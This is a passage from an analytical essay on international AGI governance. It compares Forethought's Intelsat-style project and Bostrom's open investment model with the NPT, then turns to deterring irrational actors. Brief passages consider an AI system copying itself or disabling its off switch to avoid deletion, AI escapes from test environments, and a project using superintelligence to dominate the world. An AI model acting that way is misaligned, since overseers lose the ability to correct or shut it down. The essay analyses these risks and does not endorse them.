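A country can shape the rules and still lose much of its lead. The United States did more than any other country to write the post-war trade rules, and under those rules Japan and later China caught up with much of its industry. A country can also keep a lead for decades without gaining much control over others.

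### Joining because staying out is worse

Weaker states can sign an unequal agreement without being forced to and still wish it had never existed, so their consent is a weaker defence of the agreement than governments often suggest. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber showed how this happens in *Ruling the World* (2000). If a few strong states can profitably go ahead without the others, they remove the option of leaving things as they were, and the others can only choose between joining and being left out. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power". One of his cases is Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had secured one. On his account, Mexico's leaders would have preferred that neither agreement existed.

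Suppose a state values its situation before an agreement at 10, membership at 6 and exclusion at 2 (invented figures). If the leaders go ahead with the agreement, the state joins voluntarily because membership is better than exclusion, but it is 4 worse off than before. To judge whether an agreement benefits its weaker members, we therefore have to compare membership with a world in which the leaders had not gone ahead, as well as with exclusion.

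Weaker states can sometimes refuse to join an international institution and combine against the strong instead. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insights into why states join such institutions, but disputes his explanation of why states now do less balancing against stronger powers. A coalition with a monopoly on advanced AI would give weaker states an unusually strong reason to resume balancing.

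### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) is the best test of the three claims because it openly divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of its civil nuclear industry. In return, it gets a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

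The claim that the leading powers write the rules is largely true of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A document in the National Security Archive records that the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament talks submitted the draft on 24 August 1967. But other states won changes. The draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, and Article VI, which commits parties to pursue disarmament negotiations, was added later after pressure from countries without nuclear weapons.

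The rules have also helped to preserve the lead. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, the treaty requires inspections only of the states without weapons, and each of the five can veto any amendment. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer make its renewal depend on disarmament. American and Russian stockpiles have fallen far since the 1980s, mostly because the Cold War ended and the two governments negotiated cuts with each other. But all the nuclear-armed states are now modernising their forces and several are expanding them, according to *A Broken Bargain?*, an essay from the British security think tank BASIC. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row. The immediate dispute was over Iran, but the deeper cause, according to the essay, was a belief that only one side is keeping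 the bargain.

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) examines how the five recognised nuclear powers kept other states to their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the treaty works partly as a cartel and partly as a bargain. Most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, and the superpowers coerce the few that want the bomb anyway. The superpowers can sustain this only because most states need no coercion, and they have to act together because otherwise one could exploit the other's restraint. On Coe and Vaynman's account, the two superpowers came to this view after seeing newly nuclear allies disrupt their alliances.

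Historians dispute what brought the superpowers together. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a collection of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti doubts that it was trouble with France and China. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the danger both superpowers faced once each could destroy the other. On either account, the superpowers enforced the rules for their own reasons and relaxed them when other interests mattered more. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, quotes President Carter's defence secretary saying that the United States would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme for the time being.

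India saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory from the start. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. India would have had to renounce the bomb for good while China kept its own. It had also sought protection from the existing nuclear powers but got no firm guarantee. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and the IAEA's vote list shows four states against and 21 abstaining, including India, France and Brazil. All 25 have since joined except India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their usual ban on trade with countries that reject full inspection. So the rules did not contain a large state that was willing to stay outside them for 40 years.

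There is separate evidence that many of the other 24 gained from joining, although by Gruber's test the fact that they joined does not show this. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that states could forgo the bomb if they were certain a superpower would protect them, and both superpowers had many such clients. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the spread of nuclear weapons as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. If two neighbours each value mutual restraint at 10 and a mutual arms race at 4, a treaty that holds both back is worth 6 to each, even though it also protects the lead of five distant powers. Brazil and Argentina, which both abstained in 1968, began inspecting each other's nuclear sites in the early 1990s and then joined the treaty. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons,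 but only nine have them.

India is right that the treaty is unequal. It still seems to have made most of its weaker members safer, particularly those with a protector or with a rival that was also giving up the bomb, but India had neither.

Nuclear history is evidence against the third claim, about domination. The United States lost a war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, both against enemies without nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan grew rich without them. A nuclear arsenal is good for deterring an invasion but of little use for running another country or outcompeting its industry.

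AI might differ from nuclear weapons because the same systems could speed up industry, weapons research and further work on AI. Suppose the members of an AI agreement start twice as capable as the states outside it and improve by 50% a year, while a compute limit holds the others to 20%. After ten years the members would be about 19 times as capable as the others. Critics who say that an AI treaty would be another NPT may therefore be understating how much it would favour the states already ahead.

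### Who would control an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out the most concrete recent plan for a joint laboratory. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. China could join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to take part.

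Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations on their territory unless the project approved them. The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI, using training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. It would divide its shares as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
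| All countries in good standing, partly in equal amounts and partly by population | 10% |
| Later members, companies and individuals, who would buy in stages | 23% |

Votes would be allocated according to equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values to build into the system or when to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority.

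The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone. It could also block any major decision, which would need two thirds of the vote, because all other countries together would hold at most 48%. The nine founders together would hold 67%, just over the two thirds required. If the eight allies held equal shares of their 15% and every other country opposed a major measure, losing one ally would defeat it.

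That calculation assumes that every share carries a vote. At the beginning nobody would have bought the last 23%, and companies might later buy much of it. If the two-thirds rule counted only shares that vote, the balance would be quite different:

| Which shares vote | United States | All nine founders | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No |
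| All except the 23% on sale | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| Only the founders' | 78% | 100% | Yes |

Forethought's main proposal includes a second test that would prevent this. A major decision would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four allies could block one. But the draft treaty in its appendix omits this test. Without it, the eight allies could not block anything by themselves, because their combined share is below a third even on the most favourable count. The omission may be an oversight in what Forethought describes as a work in progress, but negotiators would have to fix it, because most of the allies' influence depends on the second test.

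Enforcing the project's rules also counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself. Baruch refused to allow violators this kind of protection in 1946. The founders would have some physical means of resisting, through shut-down switches and divided model weights, but Forethought concedes that Washington might not accept the switches.

The plan is open about all of this. One of its arguments to Washington is that the project would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". The plan also accepts that the arrangement underrepresents most of humanity, and defends it as perhaps the best that the United States would accept. The nine founders have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. The first two claims about entrenchment are correct for this plan, and the case for the plan depends on whether the alternative is an American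 project with no partners.

### Why the American share of Intelsat fell

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how American control of the original Intelsat declined. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% however many countries joined. Important decisions required a further 12.5% from other members, so some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay a launch but not stop it. From 1973, a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40% and took management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

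Go-it-alone power helps explain the first agreement. The American company had already ordered a satellite before the others signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and negotiated together for the best terms they could get. They also obtained a promise to renegotiate, which Washington accepted because it cared most about the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink.

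Forethought's proposal copies the interim arrangement used for satellites. The AGI project would get permanent rules within five years of AGI being built or by 2045, whichever came first. But two of the conditions that made renegotiation work for satellites might be missing. By the 1970s, countries were beginning to build domestic satellite systems, whereas allies in the AGI project would have given up their own large training runs, so leaving would become a worse option over time. The American lead might also grow rather than shrink, as Forethought recognises. If AGI led to superintelligence within a year or two, there would be little left to decide at a conference five years later.

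The allies' bargaining power would be greatest at the start. The United States needed no allied technology to build its satellites in the 1960s, but nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines made by a Dutch company. Once the project had enough chips, a threat to cut off the supply would be much weaker. Allies who wanted a test like the six-of-nine rule, or a smaller American share, would do better to insist on it before joining than to wait for a second treaty.

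### Could the project become a world government?

The most serious version of the third claim is that whoever builds AGI first might end up governing everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the argument:

1. The builders find a way to make AGI do what they intend.
2. The project's governing board decides what the AGI should aim at, and has the last word when its instructions are unclear.
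3. AGI quickly produces superintelligence, which is far ahead of anything outside the project.
4. Nobody outside stops the project in time.
5. The board can then disarm its rivals, prevent them from building their own superintelligence, and decide how much power to give back.

Most of the uncertainty is in the third and fourth steps. If progress is slow, or the project depends on outside suppliers, others have time to catch up or to bargain. Forethought considers a world government a serious enough possibility to affect how governments design a project, but does not claim it is the likely result. The researcher who proposed the Intelsat plan has since become less confident that a joint project is desirable, partly because a very large intelligence explosion now seems less likely to him. If he is right, the project is less likely to dominate the world, but there is also less reason to create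 a monopoly.

Joint control makes the fourth step easier. Other countries might restrain a purely American project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition would have more military power than any one member, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer adversaries outside. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that a coalition is much less likely to turn into a dictatorship, because if one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

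How far the allies could oppose an authoritarian American government depends on the voting rules. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 10% chance of becoming authoritarian within a decade. The United States has 52% of the votes and so controls ordinary decisions, which means the risk for those is 10%, the same as for an American project without partners. Under the six-of-nine rule, authoritarian governments would control major decisions only if the United States and at least five of its eight allies turned authoritarian. The chance of that would be about 1 in 23,000 if each country's risk were independent. The true figure is likely to be much higher, because the same political movements spread between countries and most of the allies depend on American military protection. An ally could also remain democratic but vote with Washington under pressure. The coalition would still make it harder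 for one leader to change what the AI was built to do.

This reply reassures the coalition's members more than it reassures outsiders. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American project has a 20% chance of dominating the world and, if it does, a 50% chance of becoming a dictatorship. For a coalition, the chances are 40% and 15%. The coalition then lowers the risk of a world dictatorship from 10% to 6%, but doubles the risk that outsiders come under foreign control, from 20% to 40%. Someone in a member country, such as Canada, might reasonably prefer the coalition, while someone in a country outside it, such as Indonesia, might reasonably prefer the American project.

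Forethought argues that including every country would add less than it seems. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while then including the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military could be good, compared with 31% in the countries likely to join. The first argument shows that avoiding a dictator matters most for the range of moral views represented, but not that those views would include the interests of people outside, whose governments would have no vote on the use of a system that could overpower them. Forethought would address this by giving outsiders large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty.

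### Selling shares instead of sharing votes

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading the benefits of AGI without creating an international laboratory. One or more companies would build AGI under the law of their home country, probably the United States, and investors from any country could buy shares. Foreign governments, including rivals, could also invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for each country. The host government would regulate safety as usual but promise not to nationalise the company or force out its foreign owners.

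The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents this as a tidier version of existing arrangements. He argues that property law is familiar and well tested, and that companies could adopt the model at once, whereas a treaty might take years. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would also have a personal reason to oppose seizure of the company. He compares this to the way multinational companies bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries where the rule of law is uncertain.

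Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than a national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, he puts an American government project at 0.96, even if all Americans shared in it equally. He estimates world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and it assumes that people in poor countries who own no shares would be no worse off than under a foreign government's project. He adds that taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further.

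Profits can be shared much more widely than control. Bostrom imagines three classes of stock carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, the last perhaps reserved for founders and other key parties. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the holders of that 1% would have about 85% of the votes. The host government could still stop the company from selling its best systems abroad, whatever the shareholders wanted.

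| | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls development | Mostly the United States, with allies able to block major decisions if the six-of-nine rule applies | Company directors and whoever holds the voting shares |
| Who can stop it | Members by vote, and perhaps by shut-down switch | Mainly the host government |
| What outsiders get | A small free stake and access, if they stop large training runs | Whatever shares they can afford |
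| Competing projects | Members ban them | Allowed, unless governments add a ban |
| What it needs first | A treaty and a great deal of public money | Little beyond promises from the host government |

A minority stake offers a foreign government income and a limited say, but not much security against American power. Bostrom concedes that shareholding would not at present make America's rivals abandon their own AI projects. He thinks it might make them less desperate, and that they would have even stronger incentives to compete with a national project or a privately held company. He also accepts that China might be more willing to give up its efforts for a project run by governments than for an American company, though he thinks it unlikely to do so for either.

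### Accept, race or attack

A state left outside an AGI coalition could accept its terms, race against it or try to stop it by force. In Forethought's plan, countries that accept a limit on training would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that coalition members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade.

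The best choice depends on what the state could achieve alone and how far it trusts the promise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the coalition has a 60% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that an outsider would lose 100 if dominated and gain 10 by accepting. A major rival would lose 10 by racing but cut the chance of domination to 20%. If it attacked, it would lose 20 and have a 60% chance of ending the project. A small state would gain almost nothing by racing and would suffer terribly if it attacked.

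| Excluded state | Accept | Race | Attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state, 5% trust in the promise | −47 | −65 | −154 | Accept |
| Major rival, 50% trust | −20 | −30 | −44 | Accept |
| Major rival, 5% trust | −47 | −30 | −44 | Race |
| Major rival, 5% trust, too far behind to catch up | −47 | −60 | −44 | Attack |

The small state signs although it hardly believes the promise, which is Gruber's point again. A coalition could therefore collect well over a hundred signatures and still provoke the one country able to attack it. Larger benefits would help. If accepting were worth 20 instead of 10, the rival in the third row would need only 17% trust, rather than 33%, to prefer accepting to racing. But nobody could enforce the promise once the coalition had superintelligence, so outsiders would have more reason to trust something they already held, such as data centres in their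 own countries or part of what is needed to run the system.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 launched a rival network, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Losing the contest for satellite customers did not threaten the country's survival, and most of its long-distance communications were domestic anyway. A government that feared an AGI coalition would be in a much harder position. It might steal the coalition's model weights, cut its own safety precautions or bomb data centres, all of which Forethought expects some excluded states to consider.

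These calculations matter most for China, and the terms it is offered look poor. If China accepted the limit without buying shares, its free stake would be about 0.9%, by a rough calculation from its population. Even if it bought the whole 23% on sale, it would have about 24% of the votes, too few to block a major decision. An AGI company's profits might make a small share very valuable, but they would not protect China from a system its rivals controlled.

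China has proposed institutions of its own. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed technological barriers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal. The plans China had published by then dealt mainly with shared standards, access to the technology and help for developing countries. They gave the organisation no power to inspect data centres or halt training.

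These plans address the complaint about entrenchment because they would spread AI rather than restrict it, but they would do little to ease the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. China would also gain from hosting the organisation and shaping its standards, much as the United States would gain from holding 52% of the votes in an AGI project. So neither government has proposed a body that would put it at a disadvantage, and each can fairly accuse the other of writing rules in its own favour.

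Another route, modelled on the NPT, is for the two strongest powers to restrain everyone else together. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the NPT worked because both superpowers wanted the same thing from third countries. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's collection, asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is already eroding cooperation on nuclear weapons. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would at least include the rival most able to race or attack, which is not among Forethought's nine founders. But it would give India, Brazil and most of Europe the choice India faced in 1968, and some of them might still be able to catch up in AI.

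## What makes an actor irrational, and whether threats restrain it

A state deciding whether to accept, race or attack weighs the consequences. Critics of joint control also fear actors who would not weigh them, a fear people also had about the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1961 CIA analysts warned that more nuclear-armed states would "increase the chances for irrational and desperate action", as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The word "irrational" can cover a suicidal sect, a badly informed president and a faulty alarm, and threats affect each differently.

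Hostility and repression are not evidence of irrationality. A dictator who jails his opponents and wants to stay in power has much to lose, so a threat to his rule may restrain him very well.

### Six things the word can mean

Deterrence requires that the chance of a response, *p*, times the loss, *L*, exceed the gain, *G*. People call an actor irrational for at least six reasons, and each affects this formula differently.

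| What people call irrational | What happens to the formula | Does a threat restrain the actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choice | *L* and *G* change with mood or circumstances | Usually, but not during an impulse |
| Aims worth dying for | *L* is tiny compared with *G* | Not if it threatens only death or ruin |
| Misperception | The actor misjudges *p*, *L* or *G* | Yes, once the actor understands it |
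| Organisational failure | The leader judges correctly, but someone or something else acts | It restrains the leader but does not prevent the failure |
| Pretended recklessness | Nothing, because the leader is hiding ordinary values | Yes, though rivals may be afraid to rely on it |
| An AI system with unusual values | *L* may be zero | Only if the system values something the threat could take away |

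A person whose choices are inconsistent in the strict sense might prefer a compromise to war, war to losing face, and losing face to the compromise. No fixed values of *L* and *G* describe such a person. A more familiar example is a leader who usually weighs the consequences but might order an attack in a rage. Suppose he would do this in 2% of crises, whatever the threat. Over 20 crises, the chance of at least one such order is about 33%, and a larger enemy arsenal would not reduce it. If a second official had to agree, and refused nine in ten such orders, the chance that at least one was carried out would fall to about 4%.

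People who would die for their aims can be perfectly consistent. *The Shattered Leviathan*, an essay on irrational actors and AI governance, describes the Order of the Solar Temple, an apocalyptic group that had 442 members at its peak in 1989. Some of them were competent enough to traffic firearms and manage complicated finances. Seventy-four people died in the group's murders and suicides. Its leaders presented these deaths as a journey to the star Sirius, so threatening the leaders with death would have been pointless.

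Such people may still give up an attack they expect to fail. Suppose a believer values success at 1,000 and his own life at 10. He attacks if the chance of success is 50%, but if guards and locks cut it to 0.5%, the attack's expected value to him is only 5, less than the value of his life, so he does better to wait. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. The leaders in the earlier games who overvalue victory are a milder case.

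An actor that misperceives its situation may have ordinary aims. The aggressor in the first example of deterrence, with 10 to gain and 100 to lose, would attack if it wrongly put the chance of retaliation at 5%. A clear warning might prevent this attack, but it would not deter someone who wanted to die.

An AI system might not value survival, money or freedom, the things most threats put at risk. Suppose a system acts as if completing a task were worth 10, and its operators threaten to delete it afterwards. If it is indifferent to deletion, *L* is zero and even the certainty of deletion will not deter it. The operators could delete it before it finished, but that would physically prevent the act rather than deter it.

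A system might instead avoid deletion because it could not pursue its aims afterwards. Threatening to delete it could then work, but the system would also have a reason to copy itself or disable its off switch. Governments can still deter the people who run an AI system, but this helps only while those people control it.

### Waltz and Sagan

The best-known debate about whether threats restrain dangerous governments is between two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz argued that a slow spread of the bomb might make the world more peaceful. He thought that for threats to work, rulers had to be sensitive to the harm they could suffer, but did not have to make intricate calculations.

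Waltz's examples included Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, two rulers often called irrational. Amin slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. When Libya and Egypt exchanged raids in July 1977, Qaddafi kept the fighting limited and accepted mediation. Waltz concluded that rulers "want to have a country that they can continue to rule".

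He also argued that nuclear weapons make misperception less likely. In 1941 Japan could hope to win a war with the United States only if several unlikely events all occurred. Governments can persuade themselves that such events will occur because the results of conventional wars are hard to predict. A government facing nuclear weapons may not know whether it would lose one city or ten, but either loss is enough to deter it.

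Waltz's argument therefore requires only a weak form of rationality. It is less persuasive about rulers who would accept ruin, because his main reply is that the rulers people feared had not behaved that way. He wrote before the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, for which a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. The United States had bombed Libya two years earlier, so the threat of punishment had not stopped Libyan terrorism. But the attack was covert, which suggests that those who ordered it cared about retaliation and hoped to escape it.

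In a book-length debate with Waltz, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan replies that new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. Armed forces follow routines and protect their own interests, so officers may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger, neglect to protect their own weapons, or cause accidents. So even a leader who badly wants to survive can end up in a nuclear war.

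Waltz had answered part of this in 1981. He thought generals might be more cautious than civilians because they dislike uncertainty, and that a small arsenal would be easy to manage. In his view, a new nuclear state might hide ten real weapons among ten dummies and would have every incentive to look after them. So Waltz and Sagan disagree more about whether armed forces do what their leaders want than about whether those leaders are sane.

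### China and the bomb

China in the early 1960s is a useful case because many American officials thought it could not be trusted with the bomb. Mao Zedong, its revolutionary dictator, had told a meeting of communist leaders in 1957 that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

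Burr and Richelson show from declassified documents that Kennedy's administration looked seriously for ways to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy wondered aloud whether an anonymous aeroplane could "take out the Chinese facilities". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options for coercing China, including sabotage, a blockade, air raids, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In May, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador about China's programme, but the ambassador was not interested.

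American officials also misunderstood the programme, though they were well funded and nobody considered them mad. Intelligence analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was far too small to produce enough material for a weapon, when it was only months from doing so. The bomb that China tested on 16 October 1964 used uranium, and a raid on the supposed reactor would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

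Robert Johnson, a State Department specialist on East Asia, concluded in late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not be a major threat to American interests. He expected the same kinds of conflict as before, such as probing attacks and small border wars, and advised that "present policies require no change", as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). According to the National Security Archive, American officials also recognised, in a major State Department study that October, that the bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory.

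Johnson was largely right. China promised on the day of its test never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. But in March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, although the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons. Soviet officials then hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and by October the two governments were negotiating. The bomb had not made Mao cautious in every dispute, but he did respond to threats. That supports Waltz's view of harsh leaders more than his claim that nuclear weapons make states careful.

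The evidence for Sagan's view is also mixed. In October 1966, during the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead hundreds of kilometres across its own territory. The test succeeded, but a guidance failure could have killed many Chinese people. In Washington, however, mainly civilians, including Kennedy and Bundy, pressed for action against China. General Curtis LeMay, an air force commander known for favouring massive bombing, wrote in the memo accompanying the Joint Chiefs' list that overt force was an "unrealistic" way to make China accept a nuclear test ban. In this case the officers were more cautious than the civilians, as Waltz said they might be.

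### A false alarm in 1962

Sagan's argument is stronger on accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes how a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region.

The intruder at Duluth turned out to be a bear, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wrongly wired alarm sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told to expect no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

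The United States had been handling nuclear weapons for 17 years and had a strong incentive to avoid such a mistake. Soviet threats could not correct the wiring, and they had helped create the tension in which the pilots believed the alarm. The fighters carried weapons for shooting down bombers, so their taking off would not necessarily have started a war. The incident shows that incentives do not prevent every organisational failure, but not how often such failures would lead to disaster.

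Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls Waltz's debate with Sagan an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. Small risks do add up. If every nuclear state had a 1 in 500 chance each year of an accidental or unauthorised explosion (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 18% with two such states and 59% with nine. But one explosion would not prove Waltz wrong, because he accepted that a new nuclear state might use its weapons and claimed only that the spread of nuclear weapons could still leave the world more peaceful.

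AI developers face the same kind of problem. The escapes from test environments that led to the scientists' open letter seem more like the false alarm at Volk Field than a government-ordered attack.

### Pretending to be mad

A leader who seems irrational may be bargaining. Thomas Schelling observed that being, or seeming, fully rational and in control of oneself does not always help in deterrence. If a sane government makes a threat that would destroy both countries, its rival may ignore it because the government might not carry it out. The same threat is harder to ignore when it comes from a leader who seems a little mad.

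Daniel Ellsberg, another early nuclear strategist, worked this out in a 1959 lecture. Suppose a state would lose 5 units of value by conceding and 500 in a war. It should concede if doing so reduces the chance of war by more than one percentage point. A blackmailer therefore only needs to seem, in Ellsberg's words, "at least 1% likely to do anything". Ellsberg later said he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to American leaders.

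According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", and he called this the Madman Theory. In October 1969 Nixon secretly ordered a worldwide nuclear alert that he expected Soviet intelligence to notice, hoping the Soviet government would press North Vietnam to make concessions. Late that month, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north.

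Nixon used the alert to appear reckless, but when Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri studied it in 2003, they found little sign that it had changed Soviet policy. It did create risks of organisational failure and misperception. Most of the officers carrying it out did not know its purpose, and some of what they did was more dangerous than the White House had intended. Soviet leaders could also have thought the alert was connected with their confrontation with China.

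*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) explains why such a reputation can do harm. A state gives in to a threat only if it expects to be safer afterwards. In Ellsberg's example, the blackmailer has a 3% chance of attacking if the state refuses and no chance if it concedes. By conceding, the state gives up 5 but reduces its expected loss from an attack by 15. If the blackmailer is so unstable that he has a 2.5% chance of attacking even after a concession, conceding reduces the expected loss by only 2.5, and the state should refuse.

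She therefore distinguishes leaders whose apparent madness is limited to certain issues or provocations from those who seem mad in general. She also separates leaders with extreme aims from those who do not weigh consequences at all. Her four case studies give one example of each combination:

| | Limited to certain issues or provocations | Part of the leader's character |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme aims, pursued by calculation | Hitler over the Sudetenland: helpful | Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration: harmful |
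| Decisions that ignore consequences | Khrushchev over Berlin: potentially helpful | Qaddafi against the Reagan administration: harmful |

The entries describe what each leader's opponents believed, and McManus does not try to establish whether any of the four was really mad. British officials called Hitler a madman in 1938 but hoped his extreme demands were only about uniting ethnic Germans, so Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. His occupation of Prague in March 1939 destroyed that hope, and Britain soon promised to defend Poland. McManus presents the cases as a check on whether her theory is plausible, because many other factors affected the outcomes.

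In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a statistical study, McManus (2019) used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. She then tested whether such leaders were better at deterring challenges and whether they did better once a crisis had begun. The reputation made it harder to deter challenges. In crises it sometimes hurt and sometimes helped, depending on the circumstances. Her analysis suggests that the harm arises because opponents do not trust such leaders to keep the peace.

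News reports are an imperfect measure, because journalists may call a leader mad when he is already in many conflicts. Failed deterrence could therefore be partly a cause of a leader's reputation for madness, not just a result of it. Experiments avoid this problem, and the five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) support Nixon's theory somewhat more. Perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. These results may not apply to real crises, however, because survey respondents are not risking their own country.

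A leader who only pretends to be irrational can still be deterred, because he values the same things as everyone else. The pretence sometimes works because his rivals cannot be sure he is pretending. Under an arrangement like Plan A, a president who seemed ready to wreck data centres over a tariff might win that dispute, but the other government would then have a strong reason to take away his power to do so.

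### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, came closer than most groups to combining apocalyptic aims with the means to pursue them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a final war that his followers would survive, and the sect came to believe it should help bring that war about. *The Shattered Leviathan* reports that the sect had more than 10,000 members and over $1 billion in assets at its height. Its members included scientists, engineers and doctors.

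The sect tried both biological and chemical weapons:

- In 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo, without effect.
- In 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring at least 500.
- It used VX, another nerve agent, against three people, one of whom died.
- In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, seriously injuring 54 and affecting at least 980 more.

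The sect had hoped to kill far more people in these attacks, but it was limited mainly by a lack of skill. Its anthrax was a harmless strain of the kind used in vaccines. It built a factory to make sarin in bulk but never got it working as planned. It prepared the sarin for the subway in a hurry and spread it crudely. Secrecy and obedience to Asahara probably made the sect less competent, since outsiders couldn't point out mistakes and members had reason to hide them.

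The sect's leaders hid their crimes and seem to have wanted to stay free, but the threat of arrest probably brought the subway attack forward instead of preventing it. They attacked when they expected a police raid, apparently to disrupt it. They had already committed murders by then, so holding back would not have spared them punishment.

*The Shattered Leviathan* argues that advanced AI could have made such attacks much deadlier. This is speculative, but it fits what went wrong for Aum, which had plenty of money and recruits but lacked sound technical judgement. An AI system that supplied such judgement would have removed the sect's main limitation, but the sect would have needed access to a system that did not reliably refuse to help.

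### Dror's crazy states

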